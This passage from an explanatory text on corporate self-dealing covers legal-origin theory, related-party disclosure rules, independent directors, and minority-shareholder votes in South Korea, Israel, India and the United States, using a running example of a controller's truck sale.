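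| Share of years from 1928 to 1995 with the left or center in power | 68 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| Share of the workforce in unions, 1997 | 64 | −0.28 | −0.37 |

The researchers conclude that political variables matter only occasionally, which is true across the dozen or so laws and institutions they examined. For self-dealing, though, two of the three political variables were significant, in the direction that political theories predict. The estimates imply that a country with half its workforce in unions would score about 0.11 lower than one with a tenth. Scandinavian countries scored 0.38 below common law countries before the researchers controlled for unions and 0.23 below afterwards, although the sample also changed slightly. Labor politics may therefore explain part of the Scandinavian gap. The effect of French legal origin did not shrink, so these measures do not explain it.

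If legal origin is only a proxy for what democratic majorities want, it should not predict the law in countries where majorities do not decide it. Among 37 autocracies, however, French-origin countries scored 0.34 below common law countries, almost exactly the same gap as in the full sample. Djankov and colleagues also found that common law predicted higher scores in countries with less competitive legislatures. These results count against an explanation based on elections, but they count less against Rajan and Zingales's explanation, because an established family can lobby a dictator as easily as a parliament.

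Roe's argument about the wars fared worse. He found that, among 24 mostly developed countries, those whose economies grew faster between 1913 and 1945 later had a larger share of medium-sized companies with no controlling shareholder. La Porta and colleagues tested 34 countries and found no relationship. They point out that many developing countries stayed out of the Second World War and still have small stock markets. However, they used a different measure of ownership, so it is unclear whether the new sample or the new measure changed the result. Roe's theory is also mainly about rich democracies, so it could be right about France and Germany even if it does not explain ownership in developing countries such as Peru.

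### A century of stock markets

A country's legal origin does not change, so on its own it cannot explain why one group of countries pulled ahead of another. Rajan and Zingales collected stock market values going back to 1913. The averages by legal family, as a percentage of GDP, are:

| Year | Common law | French | German | Scandinavian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 53 | 66 | 57 | 33 |
| 1950 | 53 | 13 | 10 | 16 |
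| 1980 | 49 | 12 | 22 | 25 |
| 1999 | 130 | 74 | 126 | 105 |

Rajan and Zingales's "The Great Reversals" describes how financial markets in French-origin countries were ahead in 1913, collapsed by mid-century and ended the century far behind. If French law was bad for investors, it should have been bad for them in 1913 as well.

La Porta and colleagues checked the sources for the 1913 figures on stock market size and found problems. Cuba had the largest market in the sample, at 219% of GDP, but most of that was bonds. Shares alone came to 33%, and by far the largest company on the list, Havana Electric, was incorporated in New Jersey and had its main listing in New York. Egypt's 109% apparently also included debt, and nearly all of its largest companies were incorporated in England or France. La Porta and colleagues put Egypt's correct figure at 40% or less. They also prefer later estimates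 for France, which lower its figure from 78% to 54%, and an older estimate for the United States, which raises its figure from 39% to 95%.

Together, these four corrections would change the 1913 averages to about 64% for common law countries and 38% for French-origin ones. La Porta and colleagues admit that they picked Cuba and Egypt because the figures looked bizarre, and that a full check would also find overestimates in common law countries. A separate data set gives common law countries a narrower lead, 88% to 77%, but its French-origin average is based on only France and Belgium. Relative to the size of the economy, Britain's market was larger than France's throughout. The evidence for a reversal is therefore weak, but nobody disputes that the gap widened, and La Porta and colleagues agree that the puzzle is this divergence rather than a reversal.

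One explanation for the divergence between civil law and common law countries is how their governments responded to the Depression and the wars. Civil law countries nationalized banks and had the state supply capital, while the United States and Britain relied more on securities laws, deposit insurance and better company law. On this account, when the world became calmer after 1950, the countries that had kept their markets were better placed to use them.

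This explanation is plausible, but it gives legal origin a smaller role, in which it influences only what form legal change takes, while crises and elections decide when the change happens. The 1999 figures also fit it poorly, since German-origin countries had nearly caught up with common law ones. Much of that is due to Switzerland, at 323% of GDP. The other three German-origin countries averaged about 60%.

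### Britain before strong law

Britain poses a different problem, because it had a large stock market before it had strong shareholder rights. Its market was worth 109% of GDP in 1913, and share ownership had already begun to spread. Brian Cheffins, and separately Julian Franks, Colin Mayer and Stefano Rossi, argue that the law gave minority shareholders little protection at the time. They attribute the market's growth to trust and to financial intermediaries who put their own reputations behind the companies they brought to market.

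La Porta and colleagues think this understates the strength of the law. The Directors Liability Act of 1890 and the Companies Act of 1900 required companies selling shares to make significant disclosures and held directors responsible for inaccuracies. British commercial courts were perhaps the best in the world, with honest, professional judges and centuries of experience with fraud.

A rule against lying in a prospectus protects people who are buying shares, but it does little for existing shareholders when the controller sells the company overpriced trucks. The British evidence therefore suggests that investors will buy shares without strong rules on self-dealing, at least if they can rely on honest courts and on the people selling the shares. It does not show that Britain's law was weak by the standards of its time, because nobody has systematically compared it with French or German law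 of the same period.

Both sides agree that British shareholder rights improved enormously over the twentieth century, as the market grew. Coffee has argued that markets normally grow first, with the help of private arrangements, and that the new shareholders then become numerous enough to demand protection from legislators. This explanation is also political, but the voters who matter are shareholders, who strengthen the law, rather than workers who own no shares, as in the European bargain.

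### South Korea's reforms of 2025 and 2026

South Korea's recent reforms resemble Coffee's sequence. Its law is of German origin, and families control most of its largest business groups, the chaebol, often while owning only small stakes. By 2025 the country also had millions of individual investors, many of whom blamed these families for low share prices.

Directors had owed their duty of loyalty only to the company. This duty did not protect other shareholders when two companies in the same group merged, because the merger could be priced to favor the family at those shareholders' expense without either company losing anything. In March 2025 the Democratic Party, then in opposition but with a majority in parliament, passed an amendment to the Commercial Act extending the duty to shareholders. The acting president vetoed it after business associations warned of a flood of lawsuits.

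Lee Jae-myung, the party's candidate, won the presidential election in June on a platform that included raising the KOSPI, the main share index, to 5,000. Parliament passed the extended duty in July, along with a tighter limit on the votes a controller can cast when shareholders elect audit committee members. In August it stopped large companies from opting out of cumulative voting. A further amendment in early 2026 generally required companies to cancel shares they had bought back. These shares carry no votes while the company holds them, but controllers could have the company sell them to an ally who would vote with the family.

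The KOSPI rose by about three-quarters in 2025 and passed 5,000 in January 2026. Much of the rise came from Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix during a memory-chip boom, so the index is a poor measure of what the reforms were worth. A better test would compare family-controlled companies with similar companies that had no controlling family, around the dates when the veto, the election and the votes in parliament changed the odds of reform.

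The reforms are stronger evidence about where investor protection comes from. South Korea, a civil law country, adopted a broad duty to shareholders within weeks of an election, although legal origin theory associates such open-ended standards with the common law. Politics can also weaken protection in a common law jurisdiction, as when Delaware's legislators loosened the rules on conflicted deals in 2025 after lobbying. How much the Korean duty protects shareholders will depend on whether judges are willing to use it against controlling families.

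## Mandatory disclosure of related-party transactions

Disclosure rules rely less on courts than a broad duty of loyalty does, because they don't prohibit any transactions and leave others to object. They are also nearly universal. Enriques (2024) reports in *Related Party Transactions* that accounting standards in all the main jurisdictions require companies to disclose significant transactions with insiders, and that auditors usually review these disclosures. Countries differ on when companies must disclose a transaction, to whom, and in how much detail.

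### What each filing would reveal about the trucks

The law can make Buyer report the purchase before anyone approves it, just afterwards, or in its next annual report. The table shows what shareholders would learn under four sets of rules. The British and Italian rules are those that Djankov and colleagues recorded in 2003, and both countries have since changed them.

| Filing | When shareholders see it | James's interest | Terms | Support for the price |
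|---|---|---|---|---|
| British circular | Before they vote | Nature and extent | All material facts | Directors' statement, backed by an independent adviser |
| Italian public document | Within 15 days of the board's decision | 60% of Buyer, 90% of Seller | Assets and price | Buyer's own explanation |
| US proxy statement (Item 404) | Once a year | His name, his connection with Buyer, the dollar value of his interest | Dollar value of the deal | None |
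| Note to the accounts (IAS 24) | Once a year | Nature of the relationship | Amount, terms, unpaid balances | None |

The circular is the only disclosure that reaches shareholders while they can still stop the purchase. Enriques notes that it also gives journalists, analysts and activist investors time to press for better terms. But under the old British rules, Buyer could sign the contract before the vote as long as the contract was conditional on approval, so shareholders would mostly have had to accept James's price or reject the deal. In 2024 Britain's financial regulator dropped the separate vote of disinterested shareholders from its listing rules. A listed company now announces a large deal with an insider once it has agreed the terms. India still requires disclosure before a vote.

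Announcement at or after signing is also the European norm. The EU's 2017 Shareholder Rights Directive requires listed companies to announce material related-party transactions by the time they conclude them, and lets each member state define "material". An objector in Italy in 2003 would have found most of what he needed in the public document, including the reasons for the price, but only after the board had decided.

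The annual filings come later and give less detail. International Accounting Standard 24 (IAS 24) applies in most countries outside the United States. It covers any transfer of resources, services or obligations between a company and a related party, "regardless of whether a price is charged", so Buyer would have to report it even if it lent James the trucks for nothing. Enriques counts 857 words in the standard's definition of a related party. But the standard lets a company combine similar deals unless readers need to see one separately to understand its effect on the accounts. Buyer would probably list a purchase worth a tenth of its assets separately, but it could report ten small purchases only as part of a total for goods bought from companies under common control.

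American companies disclose related-party transactions under Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) rules for disclosures outside the financial statements. According to Mondaq's *Related Party Disclosures*, a company must report any deal above $120,000 in which a director, an officer, a holder of 5% of the shares or a member of their immediate families has a direct or indirect material interest. The rule covers deals since the start of the last financial year and any currently proposed. Shareholders receive the information in the proxy statement, which the company sends them before its annual meeting.

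If Buyer paid $10 million for the trucks, it would name James, report the price and value his interest at about $9 million, because he owns 90% of Seller. The rule requires companies to calculate that interest without regard to profit or loss. A shareholder would learn the size of the deal and that James was on both sides of it, but not whether the trucks were worth $10 million or $7 million.

Djankov and colleagues found that in 2003, 57% of common law countries and 25% of civil law countries required a company in Buyer's position to disclose every item on the researchers' list before the deal. For periodic filings, the figures were 43% and 12%.

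### Who has to read the filings

Disclosure can restrain James in several ways, and only one of them depends much on ordinary shareholders reading it. When shareholders vote on the deal, disclosure improves the vote only if they, or at least the large funds among them, read and understand it.

Disclosure can lead to a lawsuit even if only one shareholder reads it. Shareholders cannot sue over a deal they have never heard of, and where plaintiffs must name the documents they want, as in Italy, a public filing helps them identify which ones to request. A disclosure rule also makes nondisclosure a separate violation, which is much easier to prove than the self-dealing itself. Experts can disagree about the value of used trucks, but a court can simply check whether Buyer's filing mentioned James's 90% stake in Seller.

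Pressure from the press and large investors does not depend on small investors reading the disclosures, but it requires independent financial media and a controller who cares what people think of him. Enriques adds that directors may stand up to the controller more readily if they know that outsiders will see what they approved.

The share price can also respond without small investors reading anything, because a few professional traders who read the filings can move it. This protects people who buy later more than those who already own shares. If traders learn that James will make Buyer overpay Seller every year, Buyer's shares fall at once, and the existing minority shareholders bear the loss whether they sell or hold. The fall also hurts James, but mainly if he wants to sell some of his shares or have Buyer issue new ones. Enriques thinks such a signal matters little to a controller whom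 nobody can remove and whose company will never need outside money again.

### The 1964 extension of disclosure in the United States

A 1964 change in American law gave economists an unusually clean test of whether shareholders value disclosure. Since 1934, companies listed on a stock exchange had been required to publish regular financial information. Most companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers rather than on an exchange) had not. In 1964 Congress extended the requirements to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders, later lowered to 500. These companies had to register with the SEC, file financial reports, send out proxy statements and report their insiders' shareholdings and trades.

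Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, used an event study, which infers a rule's effect from how share prices moved around its announcement, relative to those of similar companies the rule did not affect. The comparison companies were listed on the exchanges, had similar size and book value, and had been under the disclosure requirements for thirty years. Shares in the over-the-counter companies that the law affected most returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. Between the first proposal of the law and its entry into force, those shares returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than expected.

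The range is wide because the estimate depends on the method. Many other things could also have helped small over-the-counter companies over a period of more than a year. The 3.5% comes from a much shorter window, so unrelated events are less likely to explain it. Both results count against the view that companies already disclose as much as investors want.

These results are weaker evidence about self-dealing. Proxy statements and reports of insiders' trades made conflicts harder to hide, but the companies also had to publish proper accounts, which would help investors even if no insider were cheating. The researchers could not determine how much of the shareholders' gain was a transfer from insiders. They suggest that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholder value.

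### Studies of related-party disclosure

The SEC's 2006 reform was much narrower. It required companies to describe their policy for reviewing related-party transactions: whether it was in writing, who on the board administered it, what deals it covered, what standard the reviewers applied and which deals had bypassed it. A few companies had already disclosed this voluntarily.

In *Economic consequences of corporate governance disclosure* (2020), Ole-Kristian Hope and Haihao Lu compared companies that began to describe their policies on related-party transactions because of the rule with those that had always done so. They collected data by hand from the proxy statements of non-financial companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, for 2004, 2007 and 2010. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the newly disclosing companies cut their related-party transactions significantly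 compared with the others. The cut was larger where the board was a weak monitor and for deals unrelated to the company's business, which are more likely to be favors to insiders. The newly disclosing companies' implied cost of capital, the return investors demand as inferred from share prices and profit forecasts, also fell. After the reform, investors demanded less extra return for the risk of related-party transactions at companies with a written policy and a formal committee to apply it.

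Comparing companies newly required to disclose related-party deals with companies that already disclosed them voluntarily gives better evidence about conduct than share prices do, but it covers only reported deals. The reform that required disclosure also raised the reporting threshold from $60,000 to $120,000, so the raw count of deals would have fallen even if nobody had changed their behavior. The comparison removes much of that problem, though perhaps not all of it if the newly disclosing companies had more small deals. The companies that disclosed voluntarily also probably differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure. Fewer deals need not mean that insiders took less value, because one large overpriced purchase can cost more than five small ones, and a company may give up a fair deal to avoid explaining it.

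Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2010), in *Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions*, studied how the market valued S&P 1500 companies in 2001, just before Congress banned company loans to directors and executives. Companies that reported related-party transactions had significantly lower valuations than those that reported none, and marginally lower later returns. The lower returns may mean that investors underestimated the problem at first, because shares discounted by the right amount should have earned normal returns afterward. However, the difference in returns is slight and may reflect lower risk instead.

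Family companies show a similar pattern. *Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?* (Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that founder-led family companies were more likely than other companies to enter into related-party transactions. These companies normally sell at a premium, but the premium was smaller for those that disclosed such deals, especially deals that looked opportunistic. Neither study can separate the effect of the deals from the kind of company that makes them, since poorly run companies may both be worth less and make more of these deals.

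Countries with higher scores on either of the two disclosure measures in Djankov and colleagues' index tended to have larger stock markets and lower block premiums. As with the index as a whole, it is unclear whether the rules caused these differences. The same problem affects a related finding, from a study of 49 countries, about disclosure when companies sell shares to the public.

### Why a higher share price does not prove less tunneling

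Suppose two companies would each be worth $100 a share if their controllers took nothing. One controller takes $20 a share and the other takes nothing. If investors cannot tell which is which, both shares trade at $90. When a rule requires the companies to disclose what their controllers take, the prices move to $80 and $100. Shareholders of the honest company gain 11%, but the dishonest controller still takes $20 a share.

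The average share price can rise after a disclosure rule even if tunneling has not changed. If investors dislike not knowing whom they are dealing with, two companies' shares might both trade at $85 before the rule and average $90 after it. Disclosure may also move prices by making shares easier to trade or by exposing a lazy manager who never stole anything. Conversely, if a rule deters a controller from further tunneling but investors had expected this for months, the price may not move on the day of the announcement.

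To measure tunneling directly, a study has to compare the price in a conflicted deal with the price unrelated parties paid in a similar one, or trace the money from one company to the other. Most studies that do this predate 2020. Among recent studies, Hope and Lu come closest, but they measure how many deals companies reported rather than how much those deals cost shareholders.

### How controllers get around disclosure

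The simplest way to avoid disclosure is to split a deal into pieces that each fall below the threshold. To prevent this, Item 404 treats a series of similar deals as one, and the EU directive adds up deals with the same related party over twelve months or a financial year. James could not avoid disclosure by selling the trucks one at a time. Under Item 404, he would have a better chance with different kinds of deals, because the company decides which deals are similar. It could leave both a $110,000 warehouse lease and a $115,000 consulting contract out of the proxy statement. It could also omit his nephew's salary, whatever its size, unless the two shared a household, because the American definition of immediate family does not include nephews.

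The $120,000 disclosure threshold may soon rise. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, from January 2026, Atkins ordered a review of the whole regulation because he said it buries shareholders in immaterial information. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda then suggested raising the threshold or replacing it with a general test of materiality, according to Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Describes Various Areas For Disclosure Reform*. He would also let companies file their review policies or post them online instead of describing them, which would change the rule that Hope and Lu studied.

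Smaller companies must currently disclose transactions above $120,000 or 1% of their total assets, whichever is less. A company with $5 million in assets must therefore report a $60,000 deal with its chief executive. In May the SEC proposed to abolish the 1% test, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In November the SEC (2026) proposed to raise the reporting threshold for executives' perquisites, such as personal use of the company jet, from $10,000 to $150,000. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the agency to finalize its disclosure reforms in early 2027.

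Uyeda is right that readers can miss an important deal among trivial ones. But a materiality test would give companies more discretion, which is already a weakness of the rules because companies must judge whether a deal, or an insider's interest in it, is important enough to report. Directors who have approved a dubious deal have a reason to decide that it is not. In *The SEC and the Courts' Cooperative Policing of Related Party Transactions*, Min collected the disclosures of the fifty largest companies on the Fortune list and doubts that the current system is effective, partly because the federal rules are ambiguous.

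A company can also meet disclosure rules with wording that tells readers very little. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the SEC sued lawyers who had worked there, alleging that they had hidden the nature and scope of Enron's deals with the LJM partnerships, which its finance chief ran. The SEC also alleged that the lawyers looked for ways to delay or avoid disclosure as Enron's share price fell in 2001.

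Auditors should catch some self-dealing, but the companies with the most to hide may buy the weakest audits. In 2017, Kohlbeck and Mayhew studied related-party transactions, audit fees and restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. According to *Discussion of Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags*, their findings suggest that deals with directors, officers and major shareholders are associated with a poor ethical tone among top managers, who then negotiate for lower-quality audits. The discussion treats causality as an open question.

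Other schemes hide the related party. James could own Seller through a chain of companies held in other people's names. Rules that require large shareholders to disclose their stakes help if the people behind the names tell the truth. An investor can also avoid disclosure by signing a lucrative contract before buying his stake. Cooley's *New SEC interps regarding Reg S-K, Item 404, Transactions with Related Persons* explains that companies need not report deals with a 5% shareholder that took place before he reached 5%.

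Insiders can also profit from a deal with an unrelated party. For example, Buyer could overpay an independent truck dealer who pays James a private kickback. In a subtler case from Enriques, a parent company has to shed part of its business for antitrust reasons. It makes its subsidiary sell assets to a weak buyer who will not compete with the parent, although a stronger rival would have paid more. The subsidiary's other shareholders lose, even though the buyer is unrelated to the parent. British and French rules have extended to deals that benefit a related party indirectly, which would cover some of these cases if they were discovered.

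Finally, a controller with enough votes may not need to hide self-dealing. Enriques cites a study by Guohua Jiang and colleagues, which found that controlling shareholders of Chinese listed companies borrowed billions of yuan from the companies between 1996 and 2006 and often did not repay it. The loans appeared in the published balance sheets, usually under "other receivables". Another study he cites, by Yan-Leung Cheung and colleagues, compared prices in disclosed deals and found that listed companies paid more when they bought assets from related parties and received less when they sold to them.

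In Chile, a more hopeful case, David Buchuk and colleagues found no sign of tunneling through loans between companies in the same business group, and connected this to reforms that required companies to disclose each such loan individually in their accounts. This fits the idea that detailed disclosure matters, but it does not show how much tunneling there would have been without the reforms. Borja Larrain and Francisco Urzúa found evidence that Chilean controllers profit in another way. When a company issues overpriced shares, the controller declines to buy any and gains at the expense of the shareholders who do. Related-party rules do not cover this because the controller is not a party to the sale.

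## Advance approval by independent directors or minority shareholders

A controller can disclose a bad deal and still go through with it. An approval rule requires someone else to consent first, usually independent directors or the minority shareholders. Most countries rely on directors, who can meet at short notice, read confidential papers and bargain over the price, which thousands of shareholders cannot do. The drawback is that the controller usually chooses the directors.

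### The special committee

An independent director has no ties to the controller or the company apart from a board seat. To vet a conflicted deal, a board typically puts two or three such directors on a special committee. The committee hires its own lawyers and financial advisers, asks for documents, bargains with the controller, and then recommends or rejects the deal. Its bargaining position is strong only if the board has promised not to go ahead without the committee's consent.

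*Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) gives the example of Google, which in 2012 wanted to issue non-voting shares so that it could keep raising money while its founders kept control. A special committee of independent directors negotiated the terms and approved the plan.

At Buyer, the committee would consist of the two directors other than James and his appointees. They could commission a valuation of the trucks, get quotes from other dealers and offer James less than he asked. But James casts 60% of the votes in director elections, so he could replace them.

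Bebchuk and Hamdani's main criticism is that independent directors depend on the controller for their seats. A controller who dislikes how a director voted can decline to nominate the director for another term and give some other reason. The minority can neither reward a director who resists nor remove one who gives in. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, compared independent directors to small chimpanzees who cannot be expected to stand between an 800-pound gorilla and the bananas. Directors may also feel grateful to the controller for the job, or hope for another from him. Controllers do sometimes make explicit threats, as at the food company Dole, where the controller threatened a director who opposed his deal, but the pressure exists without them.

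Bebchuk and Hamdani also draw on the history of companies without a controller. Chief executives of these companies once had great influence over who joined the board, and American reformers concluded that this made directors poor monitors of the chief executive's pay and performance. The reformers moved nominations to committees of independent directors and made it easier for shareholders to reject candidates. Bebchuk and Hamdani reason that a controller's outright power to elect the board should be a worse problem than the informal influence those chief executives had.

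Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that professionalism, integrity and legal duties affect how directors behave, as well as incentives. They cite studies from Korea, Taiwan, India and China that suggest independent directors raise the value of controlled companies. In one of the Chinese studies, companies with a high proportion of independent directors manipulated the prices of their sales to related parties less. The dispute is therefore about how much weight a committee's approval deserves.

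In 2025, Delaware's legislature let a committee's approval shield most conflicted deals from close court review. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) call this untenable in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*. Delaware still expects a minority vote as well when a controller buys out all the other shareholders, and they argue that directors may have even stronger reasons to favor the controller in other deals. One reason is that a company has no public shareholders and little use for independent directors after a buyout, whereas James will still decide whether the directors keep their seats after the truck purchase.

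### Outside directors in South Korea

A South Korean law of 1999 provides some of the best evidence on what ordinary outside directors achieve. Before the Asian financial crisis of 1997, most Korean companies had no outside directors. A first reform required all public companies to fill a quarter of their board seats with outsiders. The 1999 law required companies with assets above 2 trillion won, then about $2 billion, to fill at least half the board and two-thirds of a new audit committee with outsiders, and to have a committee to nominate them.

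Because the law depended on company size, economists could compare companies just above the size threshold with those just below it. Black and Kim (2012), in *The Effect of Board Structure on Firm Value*, found large share price increases at the companies the law covered. Black, Jang and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does Corporate Governance Affect Firm Value*, then asked whether investors expected the new boards to reduce tunneling. If so, share prices should have risen most where the controlling family had the most to gain from tunneling.

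The researchers measured that temptation with an index based on the same arithmetic as the example of James's trucks. For each of a company's trading partners, they subtracted the family's share of the company's profits from its share of the partner's profits, then multiplied the difference by the trade between the two as a fraction of the company's sales. The index is the sum of the results. Suppose a family is entitled to 20% of a company's profits and 70% of a supplier's, and purchases from the supplier equal 10% of the company's sales. The supplier adds (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.05 to the index. A positive total means that the family would gain, on balance, if the company overpaid.

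The researchers could calculate the index only for chaebol companies, because the chaebol also had to disclose the family's stakes in their private companies. The event study covered June to August 1999, when the government announced the reform and then published a draft. The expected asset threshold at the time was 1 trillion won, so the researchers compared 54 companies that had assets of 1 to 4 trillion won to 43 that had 0.5 to 1 trillion won.

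| Companies with 1 to 4 trillion won in assets | Number | Return above mid-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chaebol members, family gains from tunneling | 19 | 28% to 32% |
| Chaebol members, family does not gain | 16 | up to 11%, not significant |
| Not in a chaebol | 19 | up to 14%, not significant |

The group has only nineteen companies, and Black and colleagues list the modest number of large companies as an important limitation. The first announcement in June also promised a wider reform of the chaebol, and investors who expected a general crackdown would have bought the same nineteen shares. The share prices are therefore better evidence that investors expected less tunneling than that they credited the outside directors for it.

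In the accounts for 1998 to 2004, the volume of trade within the groups did not change when governance improved. But at companies where the family had reason to tunnel, more of this trade was associated with a lower market value mainly if governance was poor. The researchers infer that better-governed companies kept trading with their affiliates but at fairer prices, though they had no data on the prices. Black, Kim and Nasev (2020) later found that the companies covered by the law improved their disclosure but did not significantly change their board procedures or shareholder rights.

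These results are hard to reconcile with the view that directors elected by a controller are useless. They fit better with Bebchuk and Hamdani's milder claim, because Korean boards started with almost no outside directors and the first few may do the most good.

### Directors accountable to the minority

Bebchuk and Hamdani's remedy is to give minority shareholders a say over a few directors, who would vet conflicted deals and have no special role in anything else. The controller would still appoint most of the board and set the company's strategy. Four jurisdictions or exchanges have tried versions of this:

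- From 1976 the American Stock Exchange let companies list shares with fewer votes only if the holders of those shares could elect a quarter of the board. The rule lapsed in the 1980s, but 26 companies, including the New York Times, still had such an arrangement in 2012.
- In Italy, shareholders with a stake that the rules cap at 2.5% can put forward their own list of candidates, and at least one seat goes to the most popular minority list. A 2013 study found that minorities put forward a list in 40% of elections.
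- Israel requires two "external" directors, whom shareholders elect for three years and whose appointment the minority can veto. After a later amendment, the minority can re-elect them even if the controller objects.
- A British rule of 2014 required independent directors of controlled companies to win two votes, one of all shareholders and one of the minority. If the results conflicted, the company could hold a single ordinary vote about three months later, which the controller would normally win.

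A veto over the first appointment is the weakest of these rights. It keeps out the controller's friends, but a director who wants a second term still needs the controller's support. Bebchuk and Hamdani would therefore require the controller and the minority to agree on the first appointment, and let the minority alone decide on reappointment and dismissal. They helped design the Israeli rules, so they are not neutral judges of them.

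The usual objections are that such directors would undermine the controller's authority, sour relations on the board or serve an opportunistic minority investor, and that passive shareholders would not bother to elect good ones. Limiting the directors' role to conflicted deals mostly answers the objection about the controller's authority. Shareholder passivity is harder to dismiss, since minority shareholders in Italy proposed no list of candidates in 60% of elections. A single minority director on a board of ten also cannot block a deal alone, and so protects shareholders only by sitting on a committee that has a veto.

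### How a minority vote works

Majority-of-the-minority approval leaves the decision to the shareholders who would bear the loss, not to the directors. The company first checks whether the deal is large enough to need a vote. The law then excludes the votes of everyone with a stake in the other side. At Buyer, that would exclude James, his relatives, the companies he owns and, depending on the country, his known allies. Israeli law presumes that anyone with 25% of the shares is a controller unless someone else has 50%, as Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2019) explain in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*.

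The company sends shareholders other than the insider a notice that names the related party and sets out the terms of the deal, often with an opinion from an independent adviser. These shareholders vote for or against the deal but can't amend it. If they reject it, the insider must drop it or offer a better price.

The number of shares that decide the matter can be surprisingly small. James owns 60% of Buyer, so the minority owns 40%. If 60% of the minority's shares vote, the votes cast come to 24% of all shares, and just over half of those, or slightly more than 12% of the company, carries the deal. The rule used for counting changes the hurdle a good deal:

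| Counting rule | Yes votes needed from the minority, as % of all shares |
|---|---|
| Ordinary majority, James votes | 0 |
| One-third of minority votes cast | 8 |
| Majority of minority votes cast | just over 12 |
| Three-quarters of minority votes cast | 18 |
| Majority of all minority shares, voting or not | just over 20 |

In the last case, 83% of the votes cast would have to be in favor, so not voting would have the same effect as voting no. Most laws count only votes cast.

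*The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Tunneling*, an online summary of research by Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, lists Israel, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia and Mexico among the countries that require a minority vote on related-party transactions. Russia has its own version of this requirement, designed with weak courts in mind.

The effect of these votes is hard to measure because companies seldom propose a deal they expect shareholders to reject. A high pass rate could mean that shareholders approve anything, or that controllers no longer propose the worst deals. A study of minority votes on share issues in China, which Fried and colleagues cite, had no comparison group of unaffected issues. In Delaware, controllers choose whether to offer the minority a vote, so the deals with votes may differ from those without. A reform in Israel avoided much of this problem by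 requiring companies to hold votes on payments already under way.

### Israel's vote on the controller's pay

Many controllers run their own companies and employ their children. Before 2011, an Israeli company needed the consent of a third of the minority to pay controllers or their children more than a small statutory amount, and that consent lasted indefinitely. The 2011 reform raised the requirement to a majority and made each approval expire after three years. The rules for executives unrelated to the controller did not change, so Fried and colleagues could use those executives as a comparison group.

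A study of about 4,900 executives at 554 companies listed in Tel Aviv from 2008 to 2015 compared each executive's pay before and after the reform, allowing for company size and profits. Controllers and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less than they would have without the reform. Their median pay stayed at about a million shekels, so for the typical one the reform prevented a raise but did not cut pay.

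Some insiders took large pay cuts. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win the shareholder vote, and his pay fell by 26%. Ilan Ben Dov, who chaired a cellular holding company, gave up 83% of his pay. Of the 773 approvals by a majority of the minority shareholders, 36% came with a pay reduction, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval.

Before the reform, about 6% of controllers and their relatives dropped off their company's list of highest-paid executives each year. Afterwards, 9% to 12% did each year, while the rate for other executives did not rise. Departures from the lists were more common after an executive missed an approval deadline. Of about 300 controller executives who dropped off, about 50 kept their jobs for little or no pay, and about 30 were replaced by executives with no ties to the controller. The rest dropped off for other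 reasons, including sales of the company and replacement by another member of the controlling family.

The comparison group could mislead if companies had raised unrelated executives' pay to make the controller's look modest. Fried and colleagues found no sign of this, since unrelated executives' average pay rose by only 2% after the reform while the average Israeli wage rose by 12%. The effect was also strongest, about 20%, in companies with an approval deadline in 2011, which had the least time to prepare. It was weaker for the two best-paid executives in each company, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero after controlling for company size and profits.

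The study cannot separate the effect of the higher approval threshold from that of the three-year limit on approvals, because both took effect at the same time. Under the old rule, a controller could avoid a minority vote by never asking for a raise, and the three-year limit removed that option. A country that copied the majority requirement but let approvals last indefinitely might see a much smaller effect.

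The researchers also checked whether controllers took the money another way. Among 108 large companies with data, other related-party transactions fell by slightly more than half relative to assets, and dividends stayed about the same. The reform also required a majority of minority shareholders to approve those transactions. However, Amir Licht has argued that Israeli courts became more lenient toward related-party transactions in the same years, so controllers may have taken more from each deal.

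The companies' market value did not rise significantly, but the saving on pay was too small to have a noticeable effect on share prices. Controllers and their relatives earned about 1.6 million shekels on average, so a 15% saving was roughly 250,000 shekels (about $60,000) per executive each year, while the median company had assets of 376 million shekels. The study is better evidence that minority shareholders will use a veto than that the veto makes companies worth much more.

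### India's vote on related-party transactions

India's rule covers the kind of deal James proposed. In 2009 the technology company Satyam collapsed in an accounting scandal that came to light partly through suspicious deals with related parties. The Companies Act of 2013 and new rules from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) then required listed companies to get shareholders' approval before making material related-party transactions, and shareholders connected to the related party could not vote for them. Approval initially required three-quarters of the votes cast, but India reduced this to a simple majority in 2015.

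Li (2022), in *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation*, examined 348 such resolutions from the first two years. In 9.77% of them, more than a quarter of the votes were against the resolution, compared with 0.56% of other resolutions at the same companies. The gap arose both because the controller's votes no longer outweighed the rest and because minority shareholders voted against these deals more often. Dissent was greater at less profitable companies and at those with more foreign institutional investors.

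Li then compared companies more likely to be affected by the rule with other companies. The more exposed companies cut their related-party transactions by an economically significant amount relative to assets. Share prices rose when the rule became more likely to pass, and foreign institutions increased their holdings after it took effect.

The lost deals could include complicated but useful ones that managers gave up because they expected shareholders to misunderstand them. To check, Li tested whether companies with more related-party transactions were also more profitable. After the rule, that link became stronger at the affected companies than at the others, as would be expected if shareholders and cautious controllers had filtered out the bad deals and kept the good ones.

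This is the most direct evidence in either study that voters can tell good deals from bad, but it is still indirect. A company whose owner stopped stealing after Satyam for fear of prosecution would show the same pattern. The Companies Act also rewrote much of Indian company law, so part of the rise in share prices may reflect its other provisions.

### Can the voters be trusted?

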